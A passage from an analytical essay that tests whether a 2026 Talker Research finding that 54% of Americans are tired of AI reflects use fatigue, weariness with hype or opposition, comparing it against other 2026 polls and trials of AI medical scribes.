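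Doctors provide the best test of this, because researchers have run randomised trials of AI "scribes", which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* covers a trial of 238 doctors in which those who got a scribe had a lower workload and less exhaustion than those who didn't. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but that study had no comparison group, so other factors may have caused part of the fall. The first paper also pooled the studies on burnout, and the range of likely effects in a new setting included no effect.

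AI scribes also need checking. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a randomised trial in which doctors using an AI scribe spent about 9.5% less time on notes and had somewhat less burnout, but had to correct clinically significant errors. A doctor in that trial could be glad to have the scribe and still truthfully tell Talker that they sometimes feel tired of using AI.

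### Whether use fatigue can explain the 54%

Talker's figures on how often people use AI limit how many of the 54% who said yes could have meant they were tired of using it. Each row of the table assumes that everyone in the group on the left said yes because they were tired of using AI. The last column gives the share of the whole sample who must then have said yes for another reason, most likely because they were tired of hearing about AI.

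| Who gets tired of using AI | Share of the sample | Yes answers left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users only | 16% | 38% |
| Everyone who uses it at least a few times a week | 37% | 17% |
| Everyone who uses it at least a few times a month | 49% | 5% |
| Everyone who uses it at all | 69% | None |

At least 17 of the 54 percentage points therefore came from people who use AI less than a few times a week, or never. Daily users, who are most like Khare, make up at most 16 of the 54 points, or 30% of the people who said yes, so most of the 54% can't be exhausted from using AI all day.

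Use fatigue could still explain every yes answer, but only if 78% of users (54 ÷ 69) were tired of using AI. Even if every frequent user was, more than half of the people who use it only a few times a month or rarely would have to be too. No survey of workers has found a rate close to 78%. If BCG's 14% applied to all of Talker's users, use fatigue would account for about 10 of the 54 percentage points. The 37% from ResumeTemplates.com would account for about 26.

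The 14% estimate is probably too low, because feeling tired of AI is milder than having brain fry. But 37% may be too high, since office workers may use AI more than Talker's users, almost half of whom use it only a few times a month or rarely. Use fatigue probably explains a substantial minority of the yes answers. Being tired of hearing about AI, including milder kinds that don't amount to issue fatigue, probably explains most of the rest.

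The main uncertainty is about people who rarely use AI. Some may rarely use it because they got fed up with correcting it after using it every day. Others may say they never use AI but regularly have to argue with a customer service chatbot. Talker asked how often people use AI, but not whether they had cut down or why.

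## Whether being tired of AI means being against it

Many readers probably took the 54% as a verdict on AI itself, by way of an argument like this:

1. Most Americans are tired of AI.
2. People get tired of things they dislike or that have let them down.
3. So most Americans are against AI.

It is roughly true that most Americans are tired of hearing about AI, if "most" means about half and "tired" includes occasional irritation. The inference that they are therefore against it is much weaker, because people also get tired of things they like. A shop assistant who loves Christmas may be sick of carols by the middle of December. The conclusion is also vague, because being "against AI" could mean feeling negative about it, expecting it to do harm, refusing to use it or wanting the government to restrict it. Pollsters get different answers when they ask about each of these.

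### Tired without being negative

The Talker Research survey asked people how they felt about AI and, three questions later, whether they were tired of hearing about it. Only 30% felt negative, while 54% were tired. Even if everyone who felt negative was also tired, at least 24% of respondents (54 − 30) were tired without feeling negative.

| Assumption | Tired and negative | Tired but not negative |
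|---|---|---|
| Everyone who felt negative was tired | 30% | 24% |
| The two answers were unrelated | 16% | 38% |
| No one who felt negative was tired | 0% | 54% |

The first row is the most favourable to the argument, and even there 44% of the tired respondents did not feel negative about AI. But the results don't prove that anyone who likes AI is tired of it, because 30% of respondents felt neutral, and the 24% who were tired but not negative could all have been among them.

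Disappointment explains even less. Only 23% of users, or about 16% of all respondents, said AI had not lived up to their expectations. If all of them were tired of hearing about AI, they would make up 30% of the yes answers. Even if everyone who was disappointed or negative was tired, and no one was both, 8% of respondents (54% tired − 30% negative − 16% disappointed) would be tired without being disappointed users or feeling negative.

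Talker didn't ask non-users about their expectations, and some of them may have tried a chatbot, found it useless and given up. For disappointment to explain most of the yes answers, more than a third of the people who skipped the question would have to be both let down and tired, which is possible but seems unlikely. Some of the users who answered "Yes, somewhat" may also have been mildly disappointed, although that answer means AI did live up to their expectations to some extent.

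### Why NBC's poll was so much more negative

The minimum of 24% depends on Talker's figure for negative feelings about AI, and another poll from the same fortnight found a much higher one. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, mostly by mobile phone, with 309 answering online after getting a text message. It found that 26% felt positive about AI, 27% neutral and 46% negative. Talker started its survey two days later and found 40% positive, 30% neutral and 30% negative. If 46% is right, the minimum share who were tired of hearing about AI without feeling negative about it falls from 24% to 8%.

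Opinion can't have changed that much in two days, so the gap must come from how the two polls were done. One difference is that NBC polled only registered voters, and people who aren't registered tend to be young. But this should have made its results more favourable to AI, since Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm them and society.

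Talker also seems to have had more AI users. In its sample, 69% used AI at least rarely, while 56% of NBC's voters had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past two or three months. In the first of two surveys of a random panel in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of people who had not used it in the past month. Even if all of Talker's respondents had been heavy users and none of NBC's had, a difference of that size would produce a gap of only about 13 points, which is less than the actual 16-point gap in negative answers.

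Talker's volunteers may like technology more than other people who use it as often. Some may also approve of everything, as bogus respondents in opt-in samples tend to. But if 5% of the sample did so, removing them would only lower the positive share from 40% to 37%.

Both polls offered nearly the same five answers, from very positive to very negative with a neutral one in the middle. Talker's respondents read the list on a screen, where the top answer is more likely to be chosen, while most of NBC's heard it over the phone. The questions differed more. Talker Research asked how people felt about "the technology", based on everything they knew about AI. NBC asked for their feelings toward each name in a list, one of which was "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence". People may think of a useful tool when asked about a technology, but of layoffs or the companies behind AI when they hear only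 its name.

NBC asked voters to rate AI in a randomly ordered list that also included Donald Trump, both parties, the immigration agency ICE and Iran, after several questions about Trump's performance. This may have put some voters in a critical mood, though they still rated Pope Leo XIV 42% positive and 8% negative. Talker's question order should have lowered AI's rating, because people had just read the statement "I can never escape it", so AI's 40% positive rating there is more surprising.

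Several of these differences may have contributed to the gap, but none clearly explains it. Other polls are a better guide to which result is more accurate.

### What other polls found in 2026

In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center between 17 February and 20 March, 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years and 42% expected a negative one. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, while 34% expected the opposite. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on an annual survey with Bentley University, in which 39% said AI does more harm than good and 9% said the opposite.

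ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers the most recent of these polls, which the broadcaster ran with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, again using a random panel. The pollsters questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, according to *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) from the Boston radio station Talk 1200.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Positive | Negative | Middle answer |
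|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talker Research | 5–8 March | Feelings about AI | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | Feelings about AI | 26% | 46% | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | Impact on the US | 17% | 42% | 32% |
| Gallup | Not given | Good or harm overall | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | Good or harm in daily life | 34% | 55% | None |
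| ABC News | 9–13 October | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | None |

Talker's is the only poll in the table with more positive answers than negative ones. Most of the others were about AI's effects, and a person can enjoy using AI and still expect it to do harm. But NBC asked about feelings, as Talker did, and found more dislike than approval, so Talker's figure of 30% for negative answers is probably too low.

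Whether polls show that most Americans are against AI depends a great deal on the answer choices. Fewer than half of respondents were negative in every poll that offered a middle answer, while more than half were in both polls that didn't. Many people seem to have mixed feelings that lean negative, and they count as opponents only when there is no middle answer to choose.

Voters were about as divided when they described AI in their own words. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 14% called it innovative or helpful, 14% called it a bad idea and 12% were cautious. The share who were afraid of it or thought it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10%. Fox did not list being tired of AI among the answers. Yet in another Fox News poll, from April, 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI (Fox News (2026)).

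### Tiredness as an early sign

Even if most of the tired people were not against AI in March, they may have been moving towards opposing it. Someone who is neutral about AI but sick of hearing about it has little patience left. If their electricity bill rises and they hear that a data centre is to blame, they may turn against AI faster than someone who still finds it exciting.

Opinion of AI was getting worse around the time of Talker's survey. The share of people who expected more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in Quinnipiac's poll. Gallup's figure rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and it rose most among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31% to 27%.

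Young adults fit the explanation that hearing about AI puts people off it, but heavy users of AI don't. In Annenberg's spring survey, 89% of people aged 18 to 29 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 68% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also much more likely to expect a negative impact (53% against 32%). Among heavy users, 95% had heard at least a moderate amount, yet they were less negative than other people. Young people may have other reasons for their pessimism, such as being at the start of their careers.

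The rise was also less dramatic than it looks, because Gallup had already recorded 40% in 2023 and the 2026 figure was a return to that earlier level. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more good than harm fell by four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who were undecided a year before.

YouGov found no such change. In March 2025, 54% felt cautious about advances in AI, 47% concerned and 44% skeptical, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later, in YouGov's *AI* (2026), the figures for caution and concern were the same, and skepticism had fallen to 38%.

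If tiredness was an early sign that people were turning against AI, their opinion of it should have kept getting worse after March, and they should have started using it less.

### Tiredness as weariness with hype

The other explanation is that people were tired of the sales talk but kept using AI. The Idaho Business Review interpreted the result this way, describing weariness with hearing about AI's benefits. In Talker's survey, most people used AI, and most users thought it had at least somewhat lived up to their expectations. Someone like that isn't against AI, but may well be tired of adverts saying it will change their life.

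Other surveys from the time support the view that being tired of AI doesn't necessarily mean being against it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Among people who didn't use chatbots, 60% said a major reason was lack of interest, which is closer to boredom than to opposition. Fewer named worries about privacy or accuracy.

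Use of AI was also rising while opinion of it got worse. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that "Americans are not rejecting AI outright, but they are sending a warning."

However, using AI doesn't show that a person approves of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% of respondents expected AI to do them more harm than good and only 27% had never used AI tools, so at least a quarter of adults must have used AI despite expecting harm. Some may need it for their jobs. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) cites a February poll by the research firm Verasight in which 56% were anxious about AI's rise. Verasight described Americans as "using AI while quietly wondering if they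 should".

If people were mainly tired of hype, their use of AI should have held steady or grown after March, and their opinion of it should have changed little.

### What happened after March

Annenberg's second survey, from 16 June to 19 July, is the best test of both explanations because 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents had also taken part in the first. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 39%, compared with 42% in the spring, a difference that could be due to chance. People who took both surveys had not become more negative on average either. This is evidence against the idea that tiredness would turn into opposition within four months.

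However, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about four points. Some of the fall may be due to students being on summer holiday, since daily use dropped most among people under 30, from 25% to 14%. But it dropped by at least five points in every other age group.

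One prediction from each explanation was therefore correct. People used AI less but didn't think any worse of it, which is roughly what one would expect if some of them had just lost interest. Annenberg didn't ask whether they were tired of AI, so this is a guess.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to building data centres locally rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Wilkins cites polls for *Politico* that show a similar rise in opposition to a data centre within three miles of a person's home, from 28% in January to 41% in July.

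Opposition to local data centres is the best evidence that public opinion shifted in 2026, but it's a poor measure of opposition to AI itself. Heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60%) as people who had not used AI in the past month (64%). When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72% chose electricity costs and 64% water use.

Support for regulation is also a poor measure of opposition to AI, because many people who view AI positively want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 43% of people who expected a very positive impact from AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, a majority of those who viewed AI favourably wanted more regulation.

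In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society. Strong views were mostly negative, with 17% calling it extremely bad and only 2% extremely good. But the poll offered no middle answer, so it is hard to compare with the polls from March. If NBC's neutral voters had had to choose a side and split evenly, about 60% of the sample would have been negative, slightly more than in October. Neutral people may not split evenly, but the 57% doesn't show that opinion got worse after Talker's survey.

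Americans were also less negative in October about AI's effect on their own lives, which 50% called good and 49% bad. At least 7% must have thought AI was bad for society but good for them. Such a person could be tired of hearing about AI and worried about where it is heading, but still glad to have it.

Timing is the main problem with calling the tiredness an early sign. When Quinnipiac finished its March poll, about two weeks after Talker's survey, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good had already risen 11 points in a year. Talker had no earlier figure for tiredness, so we can't tell whether people tired of AI before, after or at the same time as they turned against it.
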